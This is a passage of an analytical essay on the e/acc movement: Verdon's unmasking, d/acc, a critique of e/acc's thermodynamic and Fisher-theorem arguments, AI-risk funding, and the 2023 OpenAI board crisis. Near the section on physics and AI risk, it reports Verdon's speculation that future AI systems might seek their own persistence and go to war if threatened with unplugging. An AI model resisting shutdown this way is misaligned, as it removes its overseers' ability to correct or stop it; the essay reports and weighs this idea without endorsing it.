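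Verdon has also said repeatedly that he supports alignment. Yet in the conversation with Andreessen he told AI companies to "stop neutering your models", and companies use alignment methods to train models to refuse some requests. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, mocked the idea of a top-down plan for aligning an AGI. A follower could reasonably conclude from that conversation either that alignment was useful engineering or that it was another form of control, and e/acc had no official document to settle the question.

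### How *Forbes* identified Verdon

Verdon had several reasons to keep his two identities apart. He had worked in a secretive research division of Google's parent company, Alphabet, where he could not discuss his projects even with other Google employees, and he was also keeping quiet about his start-up, Extropic. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that restrictions on what he could say had also limited what he could think, and that he noticed this only after he began posting anonymously. He also wanted readers to judge his ideas without knowing about his career.

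Reporters at *Forbes* identified Beff Jezos, the founder of e/acc, as Verdon in late 2023. They compared recordings of talks that Verdon had given under his own name with the voice of Jezos on Twitter Spaces, the live audio rooms where e/acc began, and the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver confirmed the match. According to Verdon, the reporters also searched company filings with the US securities regulator, looked at his private Facebook account and contacted his investors, who warned him that the article was coming. He then confirmed that he was Jezos and publicly announced his company.

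*Forbes* argued that the public had an interest in knowing who Beff Jezos was. Verdon replied that he had only just reached 50,000 followers. He also said that executives at AI companies cared about what e/acc thought of their decisions, and that they would now know where to apply pressure to silence him. This is a real harm, since he had accused large AI companies of using fear of AI to obtain regulations that would protect them from competitors. But Verdon was building an AI hardware company while he campaigned against restrictions on AI, and readers of Beff Jezos could not take that into account until they knew his name.

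The unmasking did him little visible harm. Within weeks he was discussing thermodynamics on one of the best-known technology podcasts, and his Deep Tech Week speaker profile is still titled *Beff Jezos*. Bayeslord was still anonymous at the end of 2023.

### Vitalik Buterin's d/acc

In November 2023, Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published *My techno-optimism*, which set out something like his own version of e/acc. He agreed with e/acc's supporters that people lose a great deal when technology is delayed, but he thought AI was fundamentally different from other technologies and deserved unique care.

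Buterin called his own position d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential. The idea is to speed up mainly the technologies that protect people. Unchained quotes his complaint that too many plans from both e/acc and its opponents would give a small group "extreme and opaque power". He shared e/acc's distrust of central control but accepted the AI risk movement's main premise, that AI is a special case.

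Buterin was free to adapt the name e/acc, itself a joke about effective altruism, into d/acc, which soon had more formal organization than e/acc. Buterin (2024) gave the talk *The d/acc Vision* at a one-day summit on subjects that included defense against biological threats, the security of cryptocurrencies and decentralized AI. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with roots in effective altruism, promoted def/acc, a program whose name also derives from e/acc. Entrepreneur First, a company that invests in people who want to found start-ups, hosted the program.

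Other variations have little to do with AI. *chinese peptide physiognomy* (2026), a newsletter essay, uses "bio-acceleration" to describe a trend that includes peptide parties, longevity treatments for dogs and gene editing for children.

### How many people, and how hostile

There seems to be no reliable count of e/acc's followers. Studio Dirt put Verdon's Beff Jezos account at 67,100 followers around the time he was unmasked, but many of them must have been critics and curious journalists. *Extropy* had only several thousand subscribers in the 1990s, though subscribing to a magazine is probably a better sign of commitment than following an account.

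*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) treats LessWrong as one of many hubs in a wider online culture that discusses runaway AI, and places accelerationism in the same network. Its example of the accelerationist side is Nous Research, a developer of open AI models that calls itself "The AI Accelerator Company". The paper's description is based on what these groups publish, so it can't show how often their members talk to each other, but it fits the view that e/acc and its opponents are two parts of one community.

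*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) measures hostility in AI communities on Reddit, not among e/acc's followers. In communities that favored AI, 35.6% of posts were toxic, compared with 29.1% in communities that opposed it. Of the toxic posts in the pro-AI communities, 63.5% attacked people who opposed AI. General AI communities were far more civil, and most of their toxic posts attacked AI systems and companies.

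E/acc's habit of insulting people is therefore common among those who take AI's side online. It is harder to say whether social media caused the habit, because there are no similar figures for the Extropians' mailing list. The terms "neophobe" and "neg" suggest that technology optimists could be rude without social media algorithms.

### What the Extropians did differently

Much of e/acc's form predates the movement. T.O. Morrow used that punning pseudonym in the first years of *Extropy*, and in the 1990s the cypherpunks, programmers who campaigned for strong encryption, built systems for sending anonymous email. The "/acc" suffix dates from the late 2010s, when accelerationists online divided themselves into l/acc (left-wing), r/acc (right-wing) and u/acc (unconditional). The New Atlantis reports that when Verdon announced e/acc, the political scientist Samo Burja said accelerationism was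 "now just a buzzword".

The earlier suffixes marked positions in a dispute about Nick Land among his readers. Andreessen could use "e/acc" without joining that dispute. When the founders' conversation turned to Land, he offered a summary but said he was no expert. Used this way, the suffix showed affiliation, and it let e/acc attract investors and founders whom the older accelerationists had never reached.

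The Extropians' president, More, wrote their principles, took comments on drafts and published revised versions. Even their campaign against the neo-Luddites went through a vice president, the mailing list and a conference. This process was slow and reached few people, but a critic could quote the current principles and ask More to defend them. A critic who quoted an e/acc text might be told that the passage was a joke or only Beff's opinion. Verdon and Bayeslord themselves attributed the wish to be "post-humanists" to "parts of e/acc (e.g. Beff)".

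This difference also affects how much each movement needed its opponents. More's followers shared a set of principles, and could have gone on discussing longer lives and space travel if the Turning Point Project had never bought an advertisement. E/acc's doctrine could also survive without effective altruism, since only a small part of the July 2022 text depends on it, but the group relied more on having an opponent. Its followers disagreed about alignment, about whether machines should succeed humanity and about left and right, and few of them had to accept the physics. They shared a liking for growth, which was also common outside e/acc, and scorn for the same people.

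The scorn was milder offline. When Andreessen asked what might make the conflict violent, Bayeslord disavowed any violence in e/acc's name. Verdon answered that e/acc followers and effective altruists went to some of the same parties and had interesting conversations there, and that "it's all good".

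## The argument from thermodynamics

Verdon and Bayeslord based e/acc's doctrine on physics in 2022, and Verdon was still defending that basis in 2026, though people could join e/acc without accepting any of the physics. The argument from physics looks less like the optimism of *Wired* than any other part of e/acc. It also relies on published results in physics and biology, so a reader can check whether those results support it.

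### From molecules to markets

The argument is about free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work, and entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in. Gasoline holds a lot of free energy. After it burns, the energy still exists as heat but is too spread out to do much work, and entropy has risen.

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and Bayeslord begin with Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, which they take to mean that matter rearranges itself to preserve and copy itself. They then claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to more entropy, and the rest of their argument depends on this claim. They argue that life replicates because two organisms use up free energy faster than one, and that evolution is therefore a special case of the same principle.

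Verdon and Bayeslord treat intelligence as a faster form of this adaptation, since a creature that recognizes patterns can find new resources within its own lifetime. They call the companies and states that people form "meta-organisms". These compete, and under capitalism resources typically go to the ones that are useful to civilization as a whole. Capitalism therefore finds and uses energy much as an intelligent creature does, so they count it as a form of intelligence. Their moral conclusion is that people should help this process along.

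The argument stops relying on physics about halfway through. The thermodynamics of molecules has no bearing on whether markets direct resources to the companies most useful to civilization. That is a question for economists, and there are counterexamples, such as a factory that outcompetes a rival by dumping its waste in a river while the rival pays to treat its own. The early steps, however, make claims that a physicist can test.

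### What the Crooks relation compares

Verdon and Bayeslord say that dissipative adaptation follows from the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". This name combines two different results. As *Colloquium. Quantum Fluctuation Relations* (2010) explains, the fluctuation-dissipation theorem holds only to first order, for small disturbances, while Jarzynski's result is exact for disturbances of any size. Verdon and Bayeslord evidently meant the exact results, so the mistake matters little.

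The chemist Gavin Crooks, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*, gave the example of a gas in a cylinder with a movable piston. Heat can pass through the walls, and the surroundings stay at a constant temperature. An experimenter lets the gas settle, pushes the piston in at a steady rate and records the work this takes. The molecules move differently each time, so the amount of work varies. The experimenter then does the reverse, starting with compressed gas and pulling the piston out at the same rate. After many repetitions, the two sets of results obey this relation:

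P_F(W) / P_R(−W) = exp[(W − ΔF) / kT]

P_F(W) is the probability that a compression takes an amount of work W, and P_R(−W) is the probability that an expansion gives the same amount back. ΔF is the free energy the gas gains when compressed, which is also the least work the compression can take on average. T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, so kT is roughly the energy of one molecule's random motion. W − ΔF is the work dissipated as heat.

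Suppose ΔF is 5 kT and a compression takes 15 kT of work. The experimenter has dissipated 10 kT, so the compression is about exp(10), or 22,000, times as likely as an expansion that gives 15 kT back. If the experimenter had dissipated nothing, the two would be equally likely. Everyday events such as a cup breaking dissipate far more than 10 kT, which is why nobody sees them run backwards.

The word "exponentially" in the Notes has a basis in this formula. But the formula compares a process with its own reverse, whereas Verdon and Bayeslord use it to compare two different futures.

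Suppose that a molecule in an oscillating electric field can change into either of two new shapes, and that all the shapes have the same energy. Changing into shape A releases 10 kT of heat and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in the next hour. Changing into shape B releases only 2 kT and has a 1 in 10 chance. The return from A must then be about 22,000 times rarer than the change into A, and the return from B about seven times rarer than the change into B. Both requirements are compatible with the molecule being 100 times as likely to take shape B, even though that change dissipates far less heat.

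Marsh (2022) writes in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* that a path that absorbs a lot of work is favored over its reverse, but not necessarily over completely different routes from the same starting point. Marsh credits this point to an anonymous referee.

### England's minimum for a living thing

England applied similar mathematics to living things, which are never in equilibrium. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, which a chemical physics journal published the following year, asked how much heat something must release when it makes a copy of itself. In its simplest form the answer is:

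Δs ≥ ln(g / δ)

Here g is the rate at which the thing copies itself, δ is the rate at which a copy turns back into its original ingredients, and Δs is the total entropy each copying produces, in units of k. Something that copies itself quickly and rarely falls apart has to produce more entropy each time it does.

One of England's examples was an RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and has a half-life of four years. He calculated that it must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole each time it copies itself, and experiments suggested that the reaction supplies about 10. DNA lasts for tens of millions of years, so to copy itself as fast it would have to release at least 16, more than the same reaction supplies. England found this intriguing because other scientists had argued on different grounds that RNA came before DNA in the origin of life.

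He also estimated that an *E. coli* bacterium releases less than three times the minimum heat possible given its growth rate, durability and internal order. He called it remarkable that the bacterium could copy itself so efficiently and took this as a sign that it was well adapted. This fits poorly with Verdon and Bayeslord's argument, because if nature favored the greatest dissipation, a bacterium that released so little excess heat would be a poor example of success.

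England's result gives the minimum heat a replicator must release to grow at a given rate. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) rearranges it into a maximum growth rate, which rises with dissipation. But this is only an upper limit, so a replicator can dissipate a great deal and still grow slowly.

The mathematics is better supported than its application to biology. *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015) rederived England's basic relation assuming deterministic motion instead of the random motion England had assumed. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepted the general framework but argued that it does not limit how fast living things grow and die.

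The problem is that δ refers to a bacterium turning back into the exact sugar, oxygen and other ingredients that went into it, whereas real bacteria die and break down into different substances. Kolchinsky argues that copying and this kind of decay are separate processes, so no general law connects their rates. England had estimated δ from the chance that every protein bond in a cell would break spontaneously within 20 minutes, which nobody has seen happen. Using the observed death rate instead, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, lowers the minimum to 7.6 units of entropy. England's figures put the actual production at about 330 billion. A cell releases more than 7.6 units by splitting a single molecule of ATP, its main fuel, so a minimum this low is useless to a biologist.

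Kolchinsky also found an inconsistency in the bound itself. For a population of n replicators, the minimum entropy production becomes ln(g/δ) + ln n. As the population grew, each new copy would have to produce more entropy than the last, without limit. No real replicator can do this, so if decay means exact reversal, g and δ cannot both be fixed rates per individual.

### Tests of dissipative adaptation

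Dissipative adaptation is a different result from the minimum for replicators, and it comes closer to what Verdon and Bayeslord need. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2014) compares how likely matter under an outside force, such as light or an oscillating field, is to reach each of two possible states.

In Perunov and colleagues' analysis, a state is more likely if it covers more microscopic arrangements, if matter can easily reach it and return, and if the matter releases more heat on average along the way. It is less likely if the amount of heat varies a lot between occasions. From this, they argued for a general tendency towards states that form through "exceptionally reliable absorption and dissipation of work energy".

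Verdon and Bayeslord could fairly cite this paper. But more heat makes a state more likely only if the other three factors are equal, and they often won't be. In the example above, shape B was more likely because it was easier to reach.

A state that formed by absorbing a lot of energy also does not necessarily keep absorbing it. A singer's note can shatter a glass because the glass absorbs sound at that pitch, but the fragments no longer do. Marsh describes a similar result in a chemical mixture simulated by Kachman, Owen and England. Absorbing a lot of work enabled the mixture to change irreversibly, and it ended up in states that absorbed less work than the earlier ones. In the Notes, matter adapts to capture more and more energy, but England himself helped find this case where it adapted and captured less.

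Other tests have been more favorable to the hypothesis, but only in very small systems. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) modeled a quantum system with three energy levels and found that the most likely final state was the one reached by absorbing the most work and then dissipating the most energy. *Quantum dissipative adaptation with cascaded photons* (2023) examined how widely this applies and described its results as a step towards a general principle. *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) still calls the idea a hypothesis. None of this work studied living cells or companies. Verdon and Bayeslord presented a promising idea about simple driven systems as a law that covers everything from molecules to stock markets.

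### Fisher's theorem and regulation

Verdon and Bayeslord's case against regulation rests on Fisher's theorem, which comes from biology rather than physics. The theorem relates the rise in average fitness to the variance in fitness, a measure of how much individuals differ.

Suppose half of a population has a fitness of 1.0, so that each member leaves one descendant on average, and the other half has a fitness of 1.2. The mean fitness is 1.10. In the next generation the fitter type makes up about 54.5% of the population, and the mean is about 1.109. The rise of 0.009 equals the original variance, 0.01, divided by the original mean. If everyone had started at 1.10, the mean would not have risen, because there would have been no variance.

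The theorem applies only to differences in fitness that descendants inherit, and strictly only to the part of the variance that comes from the additive effects of genes. It also covers only the change that natural selection causes while the environment stays the same. Fisher knew that mutation or a worsening environment can lower average fitness at the same time.

Economies meet these conditions loosely at best. Companies copy one another's methods, but a successful new product changes the market for everybody. Biological fitness means leaving descendants, and the closest equivalent for a company is growth. A company can grow by meeting people's needs or by getting them addicted to a product they don't need.

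Selection also uses up the variance it depends on. In the example, the mean can never pass 1.2, because by then only one type is left. A market has the same problem when one company drives out the rest, so someone who took Fisher seriously might want antitrust law to preserve competition. Verdon has come to have a similar worry. In July 2026 he argued on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, that the greatest danger was one company or country having far more capable AI than everyone else.

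In the same conversation, Verdon accused the doomers of trying to "kill variance". Hsu, who agreed with him on most things, said the doomers would probably accept as much variance as they could get, provided the risk of it going very badly for humans was as low as possible. Verdon replied that this was impossible, because disruptive inventions also come from the rare extremes.

He is right about start-ups, because when one fails, its investors lose their stake and the other companies carry on. But Fisher's theorem averages over individuals who live or die separately. If one laboratory's AI could kill everyone, all of humanity would share a single gamble. A bet that doubles the world's wealth 99 times out of 100 and otherwise destroys the world has an excellent average outcome, but after 100 such bets the chance that anyone is left is about 37%. The two sides disagree about whether AI development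 resembles this bet, and Fisher's theorem can't settle that.

### Verdon's version in 2026

Hsu recorded the conversation for a documentary at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley that Verdon called "the belly of the beast" because many people who worry about AI gather there. Verdon still presented e/acc as a moral framework built on physics, but he stressed persistence more and entropy less than he had in 2022. He proposed judging a form of life by how much energy it uses to maintain itself and how long it lasts. For a civilization, he uses the Kardashev scale, a logarithmic measure of how much energy it captures. Hsu imagined aliens visiting the solar system and being impressed that its inhabitants used half of the sun's output.

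Persistence answers the objection that a forest fire turns free energy into entropy much faster than a forest does but is not more advanced. The change also makes Verdon's argument less connected to the results he cited in 2022, since no term in Crooks's or England's formulas measures how long a civilization will last. He now relies more on the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who thinks living things persist by predicting their surroundings and avoiding surprises. Verdon said he was preparing papers with people from Friston's laboratory.

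Verdon's company, Extropic, also fits the new version better than the old one. It designs chips for what he calls thermodynamic computing, and he talked about getting 10,000 times more intelligence from each watt. Someone who wanted to produce entropy would have no reason to want efficient chips. Verdon multiplies the watts a civilization uses by the intelligence it gets per watt, and calls the result "the ultimate good". This definition treats energy only as a means to intelligence, and it also suits his business of making AI hardware.

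Verdon contrasted his measure with the aim of increasing pleasure and reducing suffering, which he associated with effective altruism. He thinks pain is a rough signal that an organism may die, and that it would be better to aim at persistence directly. When rationalists ask him why he wants to maximize suffering, he answers, "What is suffering?" and says it is not an objective quantity in physics. But goodness is not a quantity in physics either, so this objection applies equally to his own measure.

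### From what nature does to what people should do

The philosopher David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morals kept moving from what *is* to what *ought* to be without explaining how. Verdon and Bayeslord do this when they go from a "thermodynamic bias" to following the "will of the universe". Iron rusts because rusting releases free energy, but people do nothing wrong when they paint bridges to stop it. Even if physicists confirmed everything Verdon believes about dissipation, someone could accept it and still prefer a smaller civilization with happier people.

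He came close to admitting this on Manifold. He said he was trying to maximize how long civilization lasts and to be impartial about who or what belongs to it, but added that other people could try to preserve the human genome. If that choice is open to them, thermodynamics does not determine what people should preserve.

Verdon's stronger reply is that resistance fails anyway. He said "Accelerate or die," arguing that those who refuse to adapt gradually disappear and leave the future to those who adapt. Hsu predicted that if one region slowed AI down while another raced ahead, the slower region would become irrelevant.

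This turns a moral claim into practical advice, which avoids Hume's objection, but the advice is good only if accelerating helps people survive. Someone who thinks advanced AI will kill its makers would expect the faster region to die first, perhaps taking the slower one with it. Hsu's example is also a familiar argument about competition between countries, and its strength doesn't depend on England's or Crooks's work.

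Verdon's confidence is also in some tension with his fears. He told Hsu that nobody has the power to stop progress. He also described a future in which doomers create a world government, take control of AI research and stifle progress, and said he would rather die than let it happen. He reconciles the two by saying that progress will prevail on a long enough timescale, but people can cause needless suffering in the meantime. But over millions of years even a century's delay is negligible, so the trend can't be used to decide whether to build a particular AI system now or ten years from now.

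### How new the cosmology is

The Extropians chose their name as the opposite of entropy, while Verdon and Bayeslord celebrate turning free energy into entropy. Both positions rest on the same physics. A living thing maintains its own order by producing entropy elsewhere, just as a refrigerator keeps its contents cold by warming the kitchen. Max More admired the order, whereas e/acc's founders admired the whole process. By 2026, Verdon was praising intelligence, energy and growth, using several of the words in More's definition of extropy.

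Other parts of the cosmology have clear predecessors. The view of capitalism as a form of intelligence came from Nick Land, and Verdon called himself "Landian" on Manifold. Kevin Kelly, the *Wired* editor who had equated the market with evolution, wrote in his 2010 book *What Technology Wants* that technology as a whole is a self-reinforcing system with its own tendencies.

Neither More in 1996 nor Land in the 1990s could have cited England's paper on replication, which came out more than a decade later, so in that narrow sense the cosmology depends on something new. But scientists had connected life with the flow of energy long before England. Marsh traces the idea to Erwin Schrödinger's book *What Is Life?* and to the chemist Ilya Prigogine, who studied "dissipative structures", ordered patterns that appear when a strong outside force drives matter far from equilibrium. An Extropian could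 have built much the same philosophy on Prigogine's work. England's results gave e/acc more prestige than evidence, since they don't support the claim that nature favors the greatest dissipation.

Verdon's physics does lead him to disagree with the Extropians about death, the subject they cared about most. He told Hsu that he supports longevity research, but that people would already be immortal if immortality were "evolutionarily optimal". He said he doesn't need to live forever because his influence on culture and technology will outlast him. The Extropians would have called this "deathism". They thought people should overcome natural limits that harmed them, and would have seen no reason to accept the human lifespan as right because evolution produced it.

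### What physics adds against the AI risk movement

People who make the ordinary market argument, that competition will produce better AI than regulation, usually mean AI that is better for the people who buy and use it. If AI then killed its customers, the market would have failed by that standard.

The thermodynamic argument changes what counts as progress. A civilization of machines that captured more energy than humans ever did, and lasted longer, would qualify even if no humans were left. Verdon hopes for a gentler, "symbiotic" future in which people and machines improve each other, but his measure doesn't require it. Hsu asked him about people who feel that nothing could make up for the disappearance of humanity. Verdon said he understood, since evolution had given people that preference, but he urged them to step back and look at the whole system without taking sides. An appeal to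 prices or consumer choice could not support this answer, which will persuade only people who are already willing to give up their attachment to their own species.

To everyone else, Verdon's physics makes AI look more dangerous. He believes that every lifelike system works to maximize its own persistence, and becomes smarter and gathers resources to do so. AI risk researchers worry about machines that would do this. Verdon reassured Hsu that current AI systems have "little to no interest" in their own survival, because they start up, do a bit of work and shut down. He granted that this could change, and warned that threatening to unplug such machines might then provoke a war with them. His reassurance therefore depends on AI remaining an exception to his principle about lifelike systems.

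## The organized AI risk movement in 2023: open letters, money and the OpenAI board

By 2023 the AI risk movement had the money, technical staff and powerful allies that earlier opponents of technology optimists had lacked. That year nonprofits in the movement published two widely signed warnings about AI, and two directors with ties to effective altruism helped fire Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Many of e/acc's followers suspected that a single opponent was behind all three. Part of that suspicion is fairly easy to check, because most of the funders publish their grants.

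### Where the money came from

The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its chief executive, Berger (2024), reported in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that it gave away more than $750 million in 2023. AI was one of a dozen causes. The two largest grants in its history, $129 million together, funded work on malaria and vitamin A deficiency. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives a running total of more than $370 million in over 240 AI risk grants made over many years.

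The Survival and Flourishing Fund was much smaller. It distributed money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the pause letter. The fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists grants totaling about $20.7 million. The largest, $3.2 million, went to a team at the Alignment Research Center that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. For the second half of the year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) announced $21.3 million, including $9.6 million recommended by Lightspeed Grants, a separate program backed by Tallinn. These totals somewhat overstate the spending on AI, since they include grants for research on feeding people after a global disaster, a prediction market and a $60,000 project on vegan nutrition.

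Individuals could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund. The payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers 327 grants worth $12.2 million over 16 months. The average grant was about $37,000, enough to support one person for several months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also gave money to this fund, so some of the same dollars appear in both funds' records.

The movement had expected to have much more money. Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund had backed many of the same organizations, and Berger admits that Open Philanthropy had "very wrongly" predicted the fund would give tens of billions of dollars. The fund collapsed with Bankman-Fried's company in late 2022, so when e/acc became famous in 2023, its supposedly well-financed opponents were trying to replace lost funding.

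The Future of Life Institute was funded largely by one gift. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* reports that Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million in 2021, while its new income in 2023 was only $624,714. According to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying* (2026), Buterin had expected the institute to be able to sell only a small part of the tokens, but it raised about $500 million from them. Buterin, who proposed d/acc in November 2023, had therefore provided most of the funding for the institute that called for a pause that March.

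Funding has since grown. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. One $160 million grant, for a new alignment research organization called Resolution, is nearly four times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced for all of 2023.

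These sums are large for a cause but small for the AI industry, where investors valued OpenAI alone at $852 billion in May 2026. The movement's money mattered in 2023 mostly because it had paid people to study AI risk for years before politicians became interested. Berger thought policymakers would have been slower to act without this early work, and he credited grantees with contributing to Britain's AI Safety Summit and an American executive order on AI. He acknowledged that some people thought Open Philanthropy had too much influence over the debate, but said it was good for people to ask hard questions and that he wanted more funders to join.

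### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included every important developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to the pause quickly.

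During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit whether developers followed them. The letter also called for new regulators, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and a system for tracking powerful AI models and large concentrations of computing power. The tracking system was close to the panopticon Bayeslord feared, although the letter concerned data centers and not people.

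The demand for a pause was narrower than it sounded. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the institute did not want to stop all AI research or take existing products off the market. The letter proposed "a long AI summer" in which people would enjoy the systems they already had, a goal that the neo-Luddite Kirkpatrick Sale would have had little sympathy for.

More than a thousand people signed the letter at first, and the count eventually passed 31,000. Elon Musk signed, as did Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, also signed, as Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* confirms. The letter's notes cite both Bostrom's book on superintelligence and a paper that Timnit Gebru co-wrote on the dangers of language models, so the institute evidently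 hoped for support from critics who do not share the longtermists' fears.

The leading companies kept training larger models. Musk went on to build xAI, a competitor to OpenAI, which makes it hard to know how much of his support for a pause came from wanting OpenAI to wait.

### A warning from the people building AI

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that said "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signers Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of three leading AI laboratories. No leader of Meta signed. Bengio signed again, along with Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks,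 and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI.

The center's funding is one place to look for evidence of a coordinated campaign. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $4,025,729 to it in April, a month before the statement, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023). Berger later listed the statement among the year's developments that Open Philanthropy's funding had contributed to. But Open Philanthropy was already ending its support. That October it recommended another $1,866,559 as an "exit grant", meant to cover about a year of the center's costs. A grant to the center also does not explain why Hinton or Hassabis signed the statement.

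In 2023 many of AI's own developers were warning about it at the beginning of the boom, which was unusual. The New Atlantis compares this with a pattern that the scholar Carlota Perez found in the history of steam, steel, oil and computing. Engineers see an invention's potential before anyone else and promote it. Financiers then pour in money until a bubble forms and bursts, and society thinks hard about what the technology has done only after that. No rival chief executives joined Joy when he gave his warning in 2000.

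The executives may have had less flattering reasons to sign. The New Atlantis reports that others shared Verdon's suspicion that large laboratories wanted regulation for their own benefit. It also suggests that the executives had watched the public turn on social media companies and decided to befriend politicians early. The statement fits these explanations fairly well, because it required nothing of executives, who could sign it and still approve larger training runs. The signatures of Bengio, Hinton and Russell are better evidence of sincere concern, because none of them was running an AI company or had competitors to shut out.

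The statement also deprived technology optimists of an argument they had used for decades. An Extropian who called someone a "neophobe" implied that the person feared technology they didn't know firsthand. That charge didn't work against signers who had invented the methods behind modern AI. Accelerationists could still argue that these signers were wrong about the future, but questioning their motives was easier, and e/acc supporters did so when they talked about "the power hungry". Marc Andreessen developed the same accusation in an essay the following month.

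### Four votes against Sam Altman

Until November 2023 the movement exerted its influence through research, grants and open letters. Then OpenAI's board removed the company's chief executive. No earlier opponent of technology optimists had held the power to remove the head of the leading company in the field.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It restructured in 2019 to raise capital, but the nonprofit's board kept control. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but, as Confino (2023) wrote in *Fortune*, could not tell the company what to do. According to OpenAI's charter, the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." *Non-profit motives* describes a board that answered only to itself and decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI. A majority of directors could add or remove board members.

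OpenAI's board had six directors. Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever were co-founders. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. None of these three held shares in OpenAI. On November 17, they and Sutskever removed Altman as chief executive and as a director, and removed Brockman as chairman. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board." The announcement included no example and did not mention any danger from the company's technology.

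Two of the four directors who removed Altman had links to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley had sat on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Sutskever had signed the extinction statement, but Altman had signed it too.

E/acc's followers understandably thought their enemies had struck. The vote could not have passed without Toner and McCauley. The announcement was so vague that readers had to guess the motive, and e/acc's founders had spent a year and a half warning that people would use fear of AI to take control of it. Now a board that answered to no shareholders had removed the most successful executive in AI in one afternoon. Andreessen posted "E/acc!" during those days.

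The directors had the votes to fire Altman, but they could not run the company by themselves. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and executives told the board that the company would be destroyed. Altman returned within the week. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

### What the participants said under oath

Musk had sued OpenAI, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying its founding mission, and the lawsuit made the participants testify. Some of their testimony supports e/acc's suspicion.

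In October 2025 a lawyer for OpenAI questioned Sutskever about the directors' connections to a competitor. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* shows the lawyer asking about Toner, then Open Philanthropy, then its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, then Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, who helped found Anthropic with her brother Dario. Sutskever confirmed the family ties but had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's time at Open Philanthropy. He remembered that Toner had published an article praising Anthropic a month before the firing, and he considered this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI.

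Sutskever also said that after the vote, when the executives told the board that destroying OpenAI would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner answered that it would be consistent. That same weekend the board discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever did not know which side made first contact. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, but the other directors were much more open to it, and he recalled Toner being the most open. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

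The case for a different explanation starts with the fact that Sutskever began the process. At the trial in May 2026, Toner testified that he had come to her with his concerns. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, quote her as saying there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behavior involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight." Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year. He told the lawyers he had been waiting until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several people left the board.

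Sutskever set out his complaints in a 52-page memo, which D'Angelo had probably asked him to write. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of turning executives against one another. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who then briefly replaced Altman. None of the three came to the dispute from effective altruism. Sutskever had at one point supported pushing Toner off the board, which would make little sense if he was part of a plot that needed her vote.

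Sutskever is a fairly good witness on this. He still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he had little to gain by making its chief executive look dishonest. He also admitted that he had relied on Murati's word for several of the memo's stories and had not asked the other people involved, because it "didn't occur" to him. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. Altman rejected the accusations at the trial and told the jury he was honest and trustworthy.

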